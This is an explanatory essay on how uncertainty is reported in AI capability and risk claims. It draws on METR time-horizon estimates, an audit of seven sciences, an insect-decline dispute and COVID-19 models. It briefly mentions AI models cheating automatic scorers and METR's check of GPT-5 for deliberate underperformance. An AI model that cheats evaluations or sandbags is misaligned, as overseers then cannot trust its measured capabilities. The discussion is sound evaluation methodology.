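# Reporting model uncertainty in AI capability and risk claims: what other sciences show about what gets left out

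## What model-related uncertainty is, and why AI claims have it

Model-related uncertainty is uncertainty in a result that comes from the statistical, mathematical or conceptual model researchers used to reach it. A model in this sense is whatever turns evidence into a conclusion, such as an equation fitted to data, a computer simulation, or a chain of reasoning that isn't written as mathematics. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, every scientific assessment involves some form of model.

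AI researchers also use "model" to mean the AI system itself, such as GPT-5 or Claude. This gets confusing when someone fits a statistical model to an AI model's test results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) avoids the confusion by calling the systems "AIs". Using "AI model" for the system under test and "model" for the analysis is nearly as clear.

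A capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can do. A risk claim is a statement about how likely or severe harm from the model is, often expressed as whether the model is above or below a threshold. Developers make both kinds of claim in the model report (or system card) they publish with a new model, and outside evaluators make them too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models for the research group Epoch AI on the group's own work and found that none met its standard for an employee. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the research non-profit METR assessed how much risk of catastrophic loss of control the model posed (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, METR, 2025). Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute also run their own tests.

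Decisions about safeguards depend on these claims. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that many leading developers have committed to using measured capabilities to determine which safeguards an AI model needs. The developer may release the model with too little protection if the measurement is too low, and pays for unnecessary safeguards if it is too high.

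### Four sources, in a regression about plants

Simmonds, Adjei and colleagues (2022), in *Insights into the quantification and reporting of model-related uncertainty across different disciplines*, trace this kind of uncertainty to four sources, and they illustrate them with a small regression. Imagine a botanist who wants to know how temperature affects growth and fits a straight line to measurements of many plants:

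ΔHᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × Tempᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

ΔHᵢ is the change in height of plant i, and Tempᵢ is the temperature it grew at. The intercept β₀ is the growth the line predicts at zero degrees, and the slope β₁ is the extra growth for each additional degree. εᵢ covers everything else that makes two plants at the same temperature grow differently.

The **response** is the quantity that the model explains, here the change in height. The botanist may misread the ruler. An **input**, or explanatory variable, is a quantity that helps to explain the response, here temperature. A thermometer by the greenhouse door may not show the temperature at the leaves. The **parameters** are the model's numbers that the botanist estimates or assumes: the intercept, the slope and the variance σ². Thirty plants will give a less precise estimate of the slope than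 three thousand. The **structure** is which quantities the equation contains and how they connect. A straight line cannot describe a plant that grows faster up to 25 degrees and wilts above that, and this equation omits water and light. Simmonds and colleagues suggest testing the structure by comparing it with alternatives, such as a curve or an equation with more inputs.

Errors in these places have different effects. Random mistakes with the ruler become part of εᵢ, where they raise σ² and make the slope less certain. Ordinary regression therefore already allows for them, and Simmonds and colleagues recommend no extra treatment as long as the errors follow a normal distribution.

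Random mistakes with the thermometer are worse, because they shrink the estimated effect. According to *Regression dilution bias*, the observed slope equals the true slope multiplied by a "reliability ratio", which is the variance of the true temperatures divided by the variance of the measured ones. If the true temperatures have a variance of 4 and the thermometer adds an error with a variance of 1, the ratio is 4/5, and a true effect of 5 millimetres per degree looks like 4. Measuring ten times as many plants would make the botanist more confident in the 4 without bringing it closer to 5.

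A poor model structure can also make a result look more certain than it is. In 2019 Seibold and colleagues reported steep declines in German insect populations, which the press described as an "insect Armageddon". Daskalova and colleagues later reanalysed the data, allowing for differences between years. Only one of the five reported declines remained clear, according to Simmonds and colleagues.

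### The same reading of an AI claim

Now take the claim "this AI model completes four-hour tasks half the time". METR publishes claims of this form. It calls the figure the 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the AI model should succeed half the time. In an essay on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. (The hours describe the task. The AI model usually works much faster than a person.)

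| Source | Plant growth | The AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Change in height | Whether the AI model passed or failed a task |
| Input | Temperature | The time a human expert needs for the task |
| Parameters | Intercept, slope and variance | The position and steepness of a fitted success curve |
| Structure | Growth follows a straight line | Human time predicts how hard a task is for an AI model |

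Even a pass-or-fail result can be wrong. An automatic scorer can pass an AI model that cheated, and an AI model can fail because the evaluator gave it too small a computing budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes precautions against such errors. Staff first choose tools and settings on a practice set of tasks to bring out the AI model's best performance, a process evaluators call elicitation. After the main test, they check for cheating and for budgets that ran out.

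Measurements of human time are less reliable. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, this gave no usable time for 29% of the 228 tasks, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. In a separate note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. So if one person finished a task in four hours, its true length could easily be 80 minutes or 12 hours.

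The parameters describe a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. METR has to estimate its position and steepness from a limited number of tasks, few of them long. The structure depends on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for an AI model, which seems natural but can fail. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption and found that difficulty for AI models rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

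METR later added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

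Two plants side by side at the same temperature will grow by different amounts. This is random variation, which further measurement can describe but not remove. The botanist's ignorance of the true slope is a lack of knowledge, which more or better data would reduce. In the AI claim, "half the time" mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than chance on each attempt. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. Someone who wants to give GPT-5 a two-hour task is therefore mainly ignorant of which group the task belongs to, and could learn something by finding out what the tasks it always fails have in common.

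### What an interval covers

Evaluators usually express their uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range reported with a percentage, often 95%. According to the guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, that percentage is how often intervals from very many studies would contain the true value, and only if every assumption behind them were correct. People tend to overlook this condition. They also misread the percentage as the probability that the one interval reported contains the true value. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* documents that this mistake is common even among people with long experience and a good deal of education.

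For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes it with a bootstrap, a method that reuses existing data to imitate collecting new data. Suppose the botanist has fifty plants. A computer draws fifty from the list at random, returning each one before the next draw, so some plants appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the line to this new list and records the slope. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recorded slopes gives the interval. If the slope varies widely from one list to the next, a different set of plants could well have led to a different answer.

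METR does this in layers. According to Kwa and colleagues, the computer draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then the AI model's attempts at each task. The resulting interval shows how much the horizon might change with another sample of similar tasks and another set of attempts. However, each task keeps the same recorded human time whenever it is drawn, and the computer fits the same type of curve in every round. Uncertainty about these, or about anything else that stays fixed across rounds, does not widen the interval.

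*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) separates two sources of variation in a bootstrap, the original sample and the random redrawing. Extra rounds reduce only the variation from redrawing. When METR wrote its note in March 2026, its collection held no task longer than 30 hours, so no redrawn collection could hold one either, regardless of the number of rounds.

Propagation means carrying the uncertainty in each part of an analysis through to the final result and the stated conclusion. For human times, which are otherwise held fixed, one way is to draw a new plausible time for every task in every round. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, and the intervals widened by a modest 14%. A systematic error would have a larger effect, because it would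 not partly cancel across tasks. If the human times were all off in the same direction, by about as much as one person differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. Resampling the recorded times cannot reveal a shared error of this kind.

Propagating uncertainty into the conclusion requires no computation. Suppose a developer's rule demanded extra safeguards for any AI model with a horizon above eight hours. The estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes is below that threshold, but the interval extends past twenty hours. Anyone who wrote only "below the threshold" would discard the uncertainty they had computed. Simmonds and colleagues found that scientists in every field they examined rarely carry uncertainty through to their conclusions.

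### Disclosed and omitted uncertainty

Many risk claims have no interval because the model behind them is partly an argument. In its assessment of GPT-5, for example, METR measured capabilities but also used an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to judge whether the AI model was deliberately underperforming, and thought this unlikely. It also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The four sources of uncertainty still apply here. Deliberate underperformance would be an error in the response. The checklist answers are an input, and they come from the company whose product METR was assessing. The structure is the step from measured abilities to a verdict about catastrophic risk, and a bootstrap cannot put a range on that step.

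Simmonds and colleagues list good reasons for sometimes leaving an uncertainty without a number. A number is unnecessary when there is no measurement error, as when the botanist knows a plant was in the heated greenhouse after putting it there. A number can also be impractical, for instance when some of the data may be false in ways that nobody can reconstruct, so that any correction would rest on assumptions more doubtful than the data. In such cases, they ask researchers to state openly which source of uncertainty is missing from the numbers, why, and how it might change the result.

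An uncertainty is unquantified but disclosed if it gets such a statement, and omitted if it bears on the claim but the reader isn't told about it. METR's interval leaves out the noise in human times, but its March 2026 note discloses this and goes further by estimating the rough size of the effect. Correcting for the noise might lower the horizons of the strongest AI models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Disclosure doesn't require a range. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page of current measurements saying that results above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks, which is enough to warn a careful reader not to rely on them.

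Whether readers learn of the uncertainty depends partly on where they see the claim, though. METR discusses the noise in human times in a different document from the one with the headline estimates, and a person who sees only "4 hours 49 minutes" in a news story gets neither the interval nor the caveat. A vague caveat such as "results may vary" helps little more, because it gives neither the source of the error nor its direction. METR gives both when it says that noise in the human times probably pushes the highest horizons up. Even without the 30% figure, a reader who knew this could treat those horizons as more likely too long than too short.

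## An audit of published papers in seven scientific fields

Simmonds and colleagues drew up their four sources of uncertainty to check what scientists report. The team of 43 researchers chose two representative journals in each of seven fields: climate science, ecology, evolution, health science, neuroscience, oceanography and political science. They collected the original research papers those journals published at the end of 2019. The team assessed 545 papers and kept about 480 in the analysis.

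A paper often contains several models, so the reviewers picked one focal model from each. They checked whether the paper quantified and reported the uncertainty in that model's response, inputs, parameters and structure. Besides yes and no, they could answer that a source had no uncertainty to report, as when researchers assign patients to a drug or a placebo. Simmonds and colleagues excluded these cases before calculating percentages, so that they would not count against a field.

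### What the papers reported

No field covered all four sources consistently, though each source had at least one field that handled it comparatively well.

| Source | How often papers reported its uncertainty | Fields with good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Under 52% in every field | Climate science, oceanography |
| Input | Under 25% in every field | Evolution, oceanography |
| Parameters | Nearly 100% in political and health science, about 60% in ecology | Political science, health science |
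| Structure | At least 50% in at least one field | Political science |

The response figure overstates the problem, because ordinary regression already allows for random errors in the response. Most papers that give no separate figure for those errors have therefore left nothing out. Other errors need their own model. Suppose an ecologist marks 100 animals and finds 60 of them a year later. The other 40 may have died or stayed out of the traps. To estimate survival, the ecologist has to estimate how often a living animal gets caught, and how uncertain that estimate is. An evaluator has much the same problem when an AI model fails a task, since the AI model may lack the ability or the elicitation may have been poor.

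Oceanography and climate science reported uncertainty in their inputs most often, but still in just under a quarter of the papers whose inputs were uncertain. Ordinary regression does not correct for errors in the inputs, such as those from a bad thermometer. Statisticians have methods that do, known as errors-in-variables models, and Simmonds and colleagues cite work on the problem going back to 1902. They think few scientists use these methods because many have never learned them, and because there is often no rule of thumb for when an input error is large enough to matter. Repeating a measurement to find out how noisy it is can also cost too much.

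One of their good examples is a study of coral reefs, mangroves and seagrass meadows by Saderne and colleagues, who corrected their pH readings with extra data from a different method. They also carried the instrument errors in their other measurements through the rest of the analysis.

How often papers report parameter uncertainty depends heavily on the field. Political scientists normally print a standard error beside each regression coefficient, and medical researchers normally print a 95% confidence interval. Nearly every paper in those two fields reported this uncertainty. Ecologists also work mostly with statistical models, yet only about 60% of their papers did. Simmonds and colleagues attribute the difference to custom. Ecologists use many software packages, sometimes write their own models, and have no universal standard for what to print. The comparison is imperfect, because it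 can be harder to compute an interval for a home-made model than for a standard regression. Still, a convention that everyone in a field knows seems to improve reporting a lot.

Scientists also differ in how they present the uncertainty they do report. In neuroscience, 63% of papers showed it only visually, for example as error bars in a figure. More than 95% of health papers gave at least some numbers, compared with fewer than half in neuroscience and climate science. A figure lets readers judge quickly how uncertain a result is, but they need the numbers to combine the result with other studies or use it in their own calculations.

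### How firm the percentages are

The audit's percentages are also measurements, so the four sources of uncertainty apply to them. The response variable here is a reviewer's verdict on a paper. *How is model-related uncertainty quantified and reported in different disciplines?* (2022), the preprint of the audit, reports that agreement between reviewers was only 49% in an early trial and 88% in a later one, so some verdicts are probably still wrong.

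The parameters are the percentages, which come from limited numbers of papers. Reviewers covered 93 papers in political science but only 34 in health science, partly because the pandemic took up their time. If ecology's 60% comes from 89 papers, a standard 95% interval would run from about 50% to 70%. That interval is wide, but even its upper end is far below health science's almost perfect record.

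The scoring rules may matter more. The preprint counted a source with no uncertainty as reported, whereas the published version excludes such cases. Under the earlier rule, the highest rate for inputs was just under 37% instead of just under 25%, though the preprint also included a few more papers, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. The audit also uses only two journals to represent an entire field. The choice of fields depended on who in the lead author's network had time to help, and political science is the only social science among them. These limitations make small differences between fields hard to interpret, but it would take a much larger error to turn the result for inputs into a good one.

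A more serious limit is that the reviewers recorded only whether a paper quantified a source of uncertainty, not how well. They gave an interval that was far too narrow the same mark as a good one.

### The disputed insect declines

The German insect study behind the "Armageddon" headlines shows how much such a mark can leave out. Starting in 2008, ecologists spent about ten years measuring arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) in 150 grassland plots and 30 forest plots. They tested for changes in total weight, number of animals and number of species in each habitat, for a total of six tests. Five showed a decline, the largest of which was 78%.

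The model behind those results contained a trend over time and allowed for lasting differences between plots. Daskalova, Phillimore and Myers-Smith (2021), in *Accounting for year effects and sampling error in temporal analyses*, added one more term. In simplified form, their equation for the weight of arthropods in plot p and year t is:

log(weight) = β₀ + β₁ × t + plotₚ + yearₜ + ε

The slope β₁ is the trend, and plotₚ allows for some plots always having more insects than others. The new term, yearₜ, is a rise or fall that all plots share in year t, as may happen when a warm spring helps the insects in every meadow. Without this term, 150 meadows measured in each of ten years count as 1,500 separate pieces of evidence about the trend. But if insect numbers in most meadows rise and fall together, the data are closer to ten pieces of evidence, which is not many for fitting a trend.

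With the extra term, four of the five declines were no longer statistically significant. The slopes hardly changed, so Daskalova and colleagues still estimated substantial declines, but with much more uncertainty. Saying that only one decline "remained clear" therefore means that these data can no longer rule out ordinary ups and downs as the explanation for the other four, not that those four were false.

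The apparent decline depends heavily on 2008, the first year and an unusually good one for arthropods. When Daskalova and colleagues left that year out, they saw no large trend from 2009 to 2017. They also shuffled the order of the years 1,000 times to see how steep a decline might appear by chance. Only the number of arthropods in grassland had fallen significantly more steeply than in the shuffled data.

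Seibold, Hothorn and colleagues defend the original study in *Insights from regional and short-term biodiversity monitoring datasets are valuable*. They object that the new term treats each year as independent of the one before, although this year's insects are the offspring of last year's. Their model already allowed for temperature and rainfall, which they consider a more direct way to deal with good and bad years. They also point out that a decline need not follow a straight line. If numbers drop sharply and then level off, the year term can absorb the drop, and the trend seems to vanish. When they compared the years instead of fitting a line, they found declines in everything except the number of animals in forests.

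The objection about independence may not help them much. Daskalova and colleagues expected that a model linking neighbouring years would make the trends even less certain. They also got the same result, with four of the five declines no longer significant, when they kept the weather data in the model. The point about straight lines is stronger, but it supports a more modest claim. Comparing years can show that these plots had fewer arthropods after 2008, but ten years of data probably can't settle whether that was the start of a lasting decline or a return to normal after a good year.

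There is also some evidence that trends from short records can be unreliable. Daskalova and colleagues looked at 640 other series of invertebrate counts and weights from around the world and found the most extreme trends, both upward and downward, in the shortest ones. *Robust estimates of biodiversity change require high-resolution time series* describes a more direct test with 1,353 records from European rivers, each at least ten years long. Researchers shortened the records and checked whether the trend stayed the same. With nine years instead of ten, 88% of sites kept the direction of their trend and 86% kept its size. With only two years, 52% kept the direction, about what chance would produce, and 8% kept the size. If German meadows behave like European rivers, it is safer to conclude from a short record that arthropods declined than that they declined by 78%.

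Someone who read only the original paper would have had trouble learning about any of this. Daskalova and colleagues submitted their criticism in December 2019 to *Nature*, which had published the study. The journal reviewed it for nine months and then decided not to publish the exchange, which came out in a specialist journal in 2021. Simmonds and colleagues are a little overconfident in how they present the study as an example of overstated confidence. They cite the criticism but not the reply, and describe the result as what was left once the uncertainty had been "corrected".

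### Reasons for leaving a source out

Researchers seem to report uncertainty mainly about the thing they set out to find. Simmonds and colleagues noticed this when they sorted the papers by type of model. Researchers usually use statistical models, such as regressions, to estimate parameters, and papers with these models reported parameter uncertainty most consistently. They usually use dynamical models, such as physics-based simulations of the ocean, to predict a response, and papers with those models were best at reporting uncertainty in the response. If evaluators of AI models behave the same way, they will put an error bar on the score and pay less attention to uncertainty in its inputs.

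Computing power is also a constraint. An ocean simulation has so many parameters that rerunning it with different values for each one can take more computing power than anyone has. Testing more values can even make the answer worse, if it uses computing time that could have gone to a finer simulation. Suppose oceanographers run a coarse simulation many times with different parameters and get a range of results. A finer simulation might include eddies that the coarse one could not represent, and its answer might lie outside that range but closer to the truth.

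Researchers sometimes don't need to quantify a source of uncertainty, depending on what they want to claim. Doctors who use a blood test to predict an illness see only the measured value, errors included, so a study of how well the test predicts illness should use that value too. But someone managing an endangered species needs to know how many animals there are, not just how many the observers counted. In theoretical work, if the question is what happens to marine food webs when the sea warms by one degree, the one degree has no uncertainty because it is part of the question.

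The same reasoning applies to tests of AI models. Reporting that a model scored 70% on a test requires little beyond the score, but claiming that the model can do the job also requires explaining how the score relates to the job and how uncertain that relation is.

### Uncertainty that disappears before the conclusion

In all seven fields, Simmonds and colleagues found that even scientists who had calculated their uncertainty rarely mentioned it in the discussion or conclusions, which relied mostly on single best estimates or average patterns. If the botanist estimated 4 millimetres of extra growth per degree, with an interval from 1 to 7, a typical paper would report the interval in its results and then conclude that each degree adds 4 millimetres.

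When researchers mentioned uncertainty in the discussion, they sometimes described something missing from the model, such as rainfall, rather than the range they had calculated. This caveat is useful, but readers may still forget that the effect could be as small as 1 millimetre.

The published audit gives no percentage for this finding, so "rarely" could mean one paper in fifty or one in five. The finding is probably more than a general impression, though, because the preprint's required questions for reviewers included one about the discussion section.

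Simmonds and colleagues also found that some papers with more than one analysis quantified uncertainty in one and not in another, especially in ecology, evolution and neuroscience, where researchers often combine different types of analysis. A conclusion that relies on both analyses can then look better supported than it is, because a reader may assume that the interval reported for one covers the uncertainty in both.

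One reason scientists leave out uncertainty is that they compete for funding and journal space and, as Simmonds and colleagues describe, worry that it will dilute their message. In the 2013 review *Quantifying temporal change in biodiversity*, biologists admit they are sometimes reluctant to discuss measurement error in case it makes their results less credible. An AI developer reporting on its own product has at least as much reason to prefer a clear-cut conclusion.

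Research on public trust only partly supports the fear. Simmonds and colleagues cite evidence that people can react badly to uncertainty about how well a vaccine works. They also cite several studies in which openness about uncertainty made results more credible, and others in which a lack of openness damaged trust.

### Recommendations for reporting

Simmonds and colleagues make ten recommendations, and they think scientists can act on half of them immediately. The basic one is to consider the four sources of uncertainty for every model, quantify the uncertainty where feasible, and disclose the rest. They also recommend that scientists report at least some of the uncertainty as numbers, ideally with a figure as well, and include it in their conclusions. A botanist who followed this advice would conclude that "each degree adds between 1 and 7 millimetres, most likely about 4".

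Simmonds and colleagues suggest that every paper should have a section on uncertainty, in the supplement if necessary. In it, researchers would list the sources of uncertainty they quantified and the ones they did not, and say how far they mean their claims to apply. Stating the scope would have been useful in the insect dispute, where a claim about ten particular years and a claim about a lasting trend needed different models. Simmonds and colleagues also want journals to expect some mention of uncertainty in the conclusions, which might reassure researchers who worry that an honest range will make their paper look weak beside a competitor's.

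Their more detailed guidelines vary with the type of model. For a regression, they ask for an interval or a standard error for every unknown parameter, and for a correction or an error estimate when the inputs are noisy. When an input comes from another model, as when ecologists use a climate forecast to predict where a species will live in 2080, the prediction should include the full uncertainty of the forecast. Similarly, when the conclusion of a developer's risk assessment depends on an estimated capability, the risk can hardly be more certain than the capability.

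For model structure, the advice is to compare or average the results of several models. Fan and colleagues, for example, ran a climate model of the Tibetan Plateau with two treatments of sunlight, one of which accounted for the mountains in three dimensions, and reported both sets of results. Researchers should also publish their code and data so that others can try a structure the original researchers did not think of. Daskalova and colleagues could test a year effect because the original insect data were public.

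A paper could follow all this advice and still mislead, for example by reporting a badly calculated interval. Simmonds and colleagues therefore warn against treating the four sources as a checklist. They add that a result can have large uncertainties that come from outside the model. In several of their remaining recommendations, they ask for research that would make good practice easier, such as tools that show when an input error matters. They also ask for better ways to quantify uncertainty in complex models, including those that use machine learning.

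## Epidemic models: the CovidSim forecasts and uncertain parameters

Epidemiologists often work with simulations that have hundreds of parameters, and in an emergency they have little time to test them. On 16 March 2020 a group at Imperial College London published projections of COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain and the United States, computed with a simulation known as CovidSim. The projections contributed to the British government's shift from slowing the epidemic to suppressing it, and a national lockdown followed about a week later.

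### What Imperial College published

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a simulation they had built for pandemic influenza. The simulation uses census and commuting data to assign an artificial population to households, schools and workplaces. Infected people can pass on the virus in these places or in the community. Some go to hospital and some die, at rates that depend on their age. The researchers represent a policy by changing how often people meet. Closing schools, for instance, removes contacts at school but raises contacts within students' families by 50%.

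Ferguson and colleagues projected that if nobody did anything to stop the virus, which they considered unlikely, 81% of people would catch it and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s apart from others would halve the deaths, but patients would still need at least eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. They concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. They projected between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths over two years if distancing for everyone and school closures were added, and switched on whenever intensive care cases passed a threshold.

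That last range covers different scenarios. Each number in the tables is a single projection for one combination of policy, threshold and R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The tables show deaths rising as R₀ increases from 2.0 to 2.6, but they don't show how likely each value of R₀ is or how far off each projection might be.

Ferguson and colleagues reported an interval for one important parameter but not for their forecast of deaths. They estimated that the virus killed 0.9% of the people it infected, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 1.4%. If nobody acts, deaths are roughly proportional to this percentage, so applying this interval would turn the forecast of 510,000 deaths into a range from about 230,000 to 790,000.

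The researchers' case for suppression was much firmer than any particular number of deaths they forecast. They found that the relative effectiveness of the policies hardly changed when they varied R₀ or lowered the fatality rate to 0.25%. Even if they had overestimated the demand for intensive care by a factor of two, the milder policy would still have required four times the available beds. They also warned of "very large uncertainties" about transmission, the effects of the policies and people's behaviour.

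### Rerunning the simulation

In a study published in 2021, a team that included Wouter Edeling in Amsterdam and Peter Coveney in London tested how much CovidSim's projected deaths depended on its parameters. The model had 940 parameters, far too many to vary together, and many of them, such as those for vaccination, had no role in a COVID-19 run. With advice from the Imperial group, the team picked 60 that seemed worth testing and varied them in three exploratory rounds, which narrowed the list to 19. It gave each of the 19 a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely.

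Even with only 19 parameters, trying three values of each in every combination would take more than a billion runs. The team instead used a method that concentrates on the parameters that most affect the simulated deaths. It starts with one value for each parameter, then tries others and compares the simulated deaths with the number predicted from earlier runs. Where the difference is largest, it adds more values, including combinations of parameters. Parameters that make little difference stay at one value or a few. This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

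Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario, which had an R₀ of 2.4 and a low threshold for switching on distancing and closures. The new runs averaged almost twice as many deaths, and their distribution had a long tail, with a small chance of five or six times the original figure. The original projection was near the lower end of the 68% interval, so roughly five-sixths of the distribution lay above it.

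One likely reason is that infections multiply. Suppose an epidemic lasts ten rounds of infection, and the true growth per round could be 10% higher or 10% lower than a researcher assumes. After ten rounds, the higher rate gives 2.6 times as many infections as expected, and the lower rate gives 0.35 times as many. The average of the two is nearly 1.5 times the expected number, even though the errors in the growth rate average to zero. A single run with best-guess parameters can therefore fall well below the average outcome.

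To measure how much the code magnified uncertainty, the team divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean. The average for the 19 parameters was about 20%. For deaths it was 61% in the stricter scenario and 39% in the other, so the code roughly tripled the uncertainty in the first and doubled it in the second. Comparing output with input uncertainty is useful because the team chose the parameter ranges partly by judgement. For example, they let one contact rate vary by 20% either way, but could as easily have chosen 15%.

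### How a sensitivity analysis divides up the uncertainty

A sensitivity analysis shows which parameters the variation in the result comes from. Imagine a simulation with only two uncertain parameters, how well social distancing works and how quickly sick people isolate. Each has two equally likely values, and the four runs give these deaths, in thousands:

| | Quick isolation | Slow isolation | Average |
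|---|---|---|---|
| Strong distancing | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Weak distancing | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Average | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The variance of the four results, which is their average squared distance from 30, is 350. Averaging over isolation gives 15 and 45 for the two levels of distancing. Their variance is 225, so distancing accounts for 64% of the total. The same calculation for isolation, with averages of 20 and 40, gives 100, or 29%. The remaining 7% comes from an interaction, because slow isolation adds 10,000 deaths when distancing is strong and 30,000 when it is weak.

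In general, the share of parameter i, called its first-order Sobol index, is

Sᵢ = V(E[q | ξᵢ]) / V(q)

where q is the result, ξᵢ is the parameter, E[q | ξᵢ] is the average result when that parameter has a given value, and V is the variance.

Three parameters accounted for about half of the variance in CovidSim's predicted deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the other: the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before case isolation starts, and the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious). The latent period mattered most only briefly, early on, and after that most of the uncertainty came from parameters for policy and behaviour. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* describes a similar result for another simulation, where most of the uncertainty came from how a strategy would be implemented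 and taken up rather than from the disease.

These shares depend on the ranges the researchers choose. A parameter with a very narrow range will seem unimportant, and one they hold fixed gets a share of zero however wrong its value is. In the toy example, distancing would account for none of the variance if someone had assumed it was strong.

### What happened to the real death toll

The University of Amsterdam (2020) pointed out that the average of the new runs was closer to the actual death toll than Imperial's figure. But the projections for the stricter scenario were still far below recorded deaths. The team then tried a scenario with the assumptions that had produced the most deaths in Report 9, including an R₀ of 2.6. The resulting distribution was better, but it still didn't capture the recorded deaths well. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too late, probably because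 the real one had started earlier than Report 9 assumed.

Varying 19 parameters produced a wide interval that still did not contain the actual outcome. Within each set of runs, the start of the epidemic, the policy thresholds and the structure of the simulation stayed fixed. In a philosophical study of how modellers communicated these uncertainties, Nguyen (2024) notes that CovidSim had no care homes, where COVID-19 did disproportionate harm. Changing the existing parameters could not have corrected this omission.

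The interval would still have been useful to a minister. One run of the second scenario reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other plausible parameter values the same simulation reached that number in less than 200 days. A single projection can also show fewer intensive care patients than available beds when there is a considerable chance that patients will outnumber beds.

Ferguson and two colleagues later released files that reproduce the tables, and *CovidSim Report 9* records that they received an independent certificate of reproducibility. Reproducibility doesn't show that the results are accurate, since a simulation can give the same wrong number every time.

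### How often a 95% interval contains the outcome

Researchers need many predictions and outcomes, not just those from one epidemic, to tell whether a modeller's intervals are generally too narrow. They can then calculate coverage, the share of intervals that contained the actual outcome. For 95% intervals, coverage should be about 95%.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams before anyone knew the outcomes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) evaluates 28 models' forecasts of deaths in the 50 states, made one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. One of the 28 was the hub's own combination of the submitted forecasts.

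The combined forecast's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. For the other 27 models, that share ranged from 31% to 93%, with a median of 78%. The median model's intervals therefore missed the outcome 22% of the time, more than four times the expected 5%.

The hub also included a simple baseline, which assumed that deaths would stay at last week's level and based its interval on how much they had changed from week to week in the past. Its coverage was 88%, and only two of the other single models did better. Many teams' more detailed models predicted deaths more accurately than the baseline, but their intervals were a worse guide to how wrong the predictions might be.

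Coverage is a limited test because a forecaster could achieve it with very wide intervals, so Cramer and colleagues also used a score that penalises both misses and width. The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline on that score. A good average can also hide failures at important moments. Models tended to predict too few deaths when deaths were rising, and in some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, even the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

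An AI evaluator could build up the same kind of record by repeatedly predicting how new AI models would score on a test. A single claim that an AI model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe offers no comparable series of predictions to count.

### Projections that are not forecasts

Modellers can reasonably reply to anyone who faults CovidSim for getting the death toll wrong that it produced scenario projections, which estimate what would happen if certain assumptions held, rather than forecasts of what will happen. On its page for Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), the British government warns readers not to interpret the results as a forecast and calls them "illustrative outputs under a set of assumptions". Edeling and Coveney's team also acknowledged that the Imperial group had never claimed its parameters would match the deaths of the following months.

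This defence works better for assumptions about policy than for assumptions about the disease. A government chooses the threshold for closing schools, so it is fair to ask what would follow from a given threshold. R₀ and the fatality rate are facts about a virus and a population, so uncertainty about them still matters after the policy is fixed.

The wording of Report 9 didn't help either, because Ferguson and colleagues repeatedly wrote "we predict". The government's warning appeared in June, three months after the decision. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the UK's Covid inquiry concluded that ministers had failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenario modelling. Nguyen adds that a general warning about assumptions is of little use to decision-makers because it doesn't show how far reality might be from the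 simulation. He wants modellers to give their own judgement of that gap as well.

Researchers can test projections without blaming modellers for assumptions that turned out false. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) did so in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, which covers a sister project of the forecast hub in which teams made projections three months to a year ahead. New variants often made the scenarios obsolete, on average after 22 weeks. To judge the models themselves, Howerton and colleagues selected the scenarios and weeks in which the assumptions had stayed closest to reality, which made up 31% of the total.

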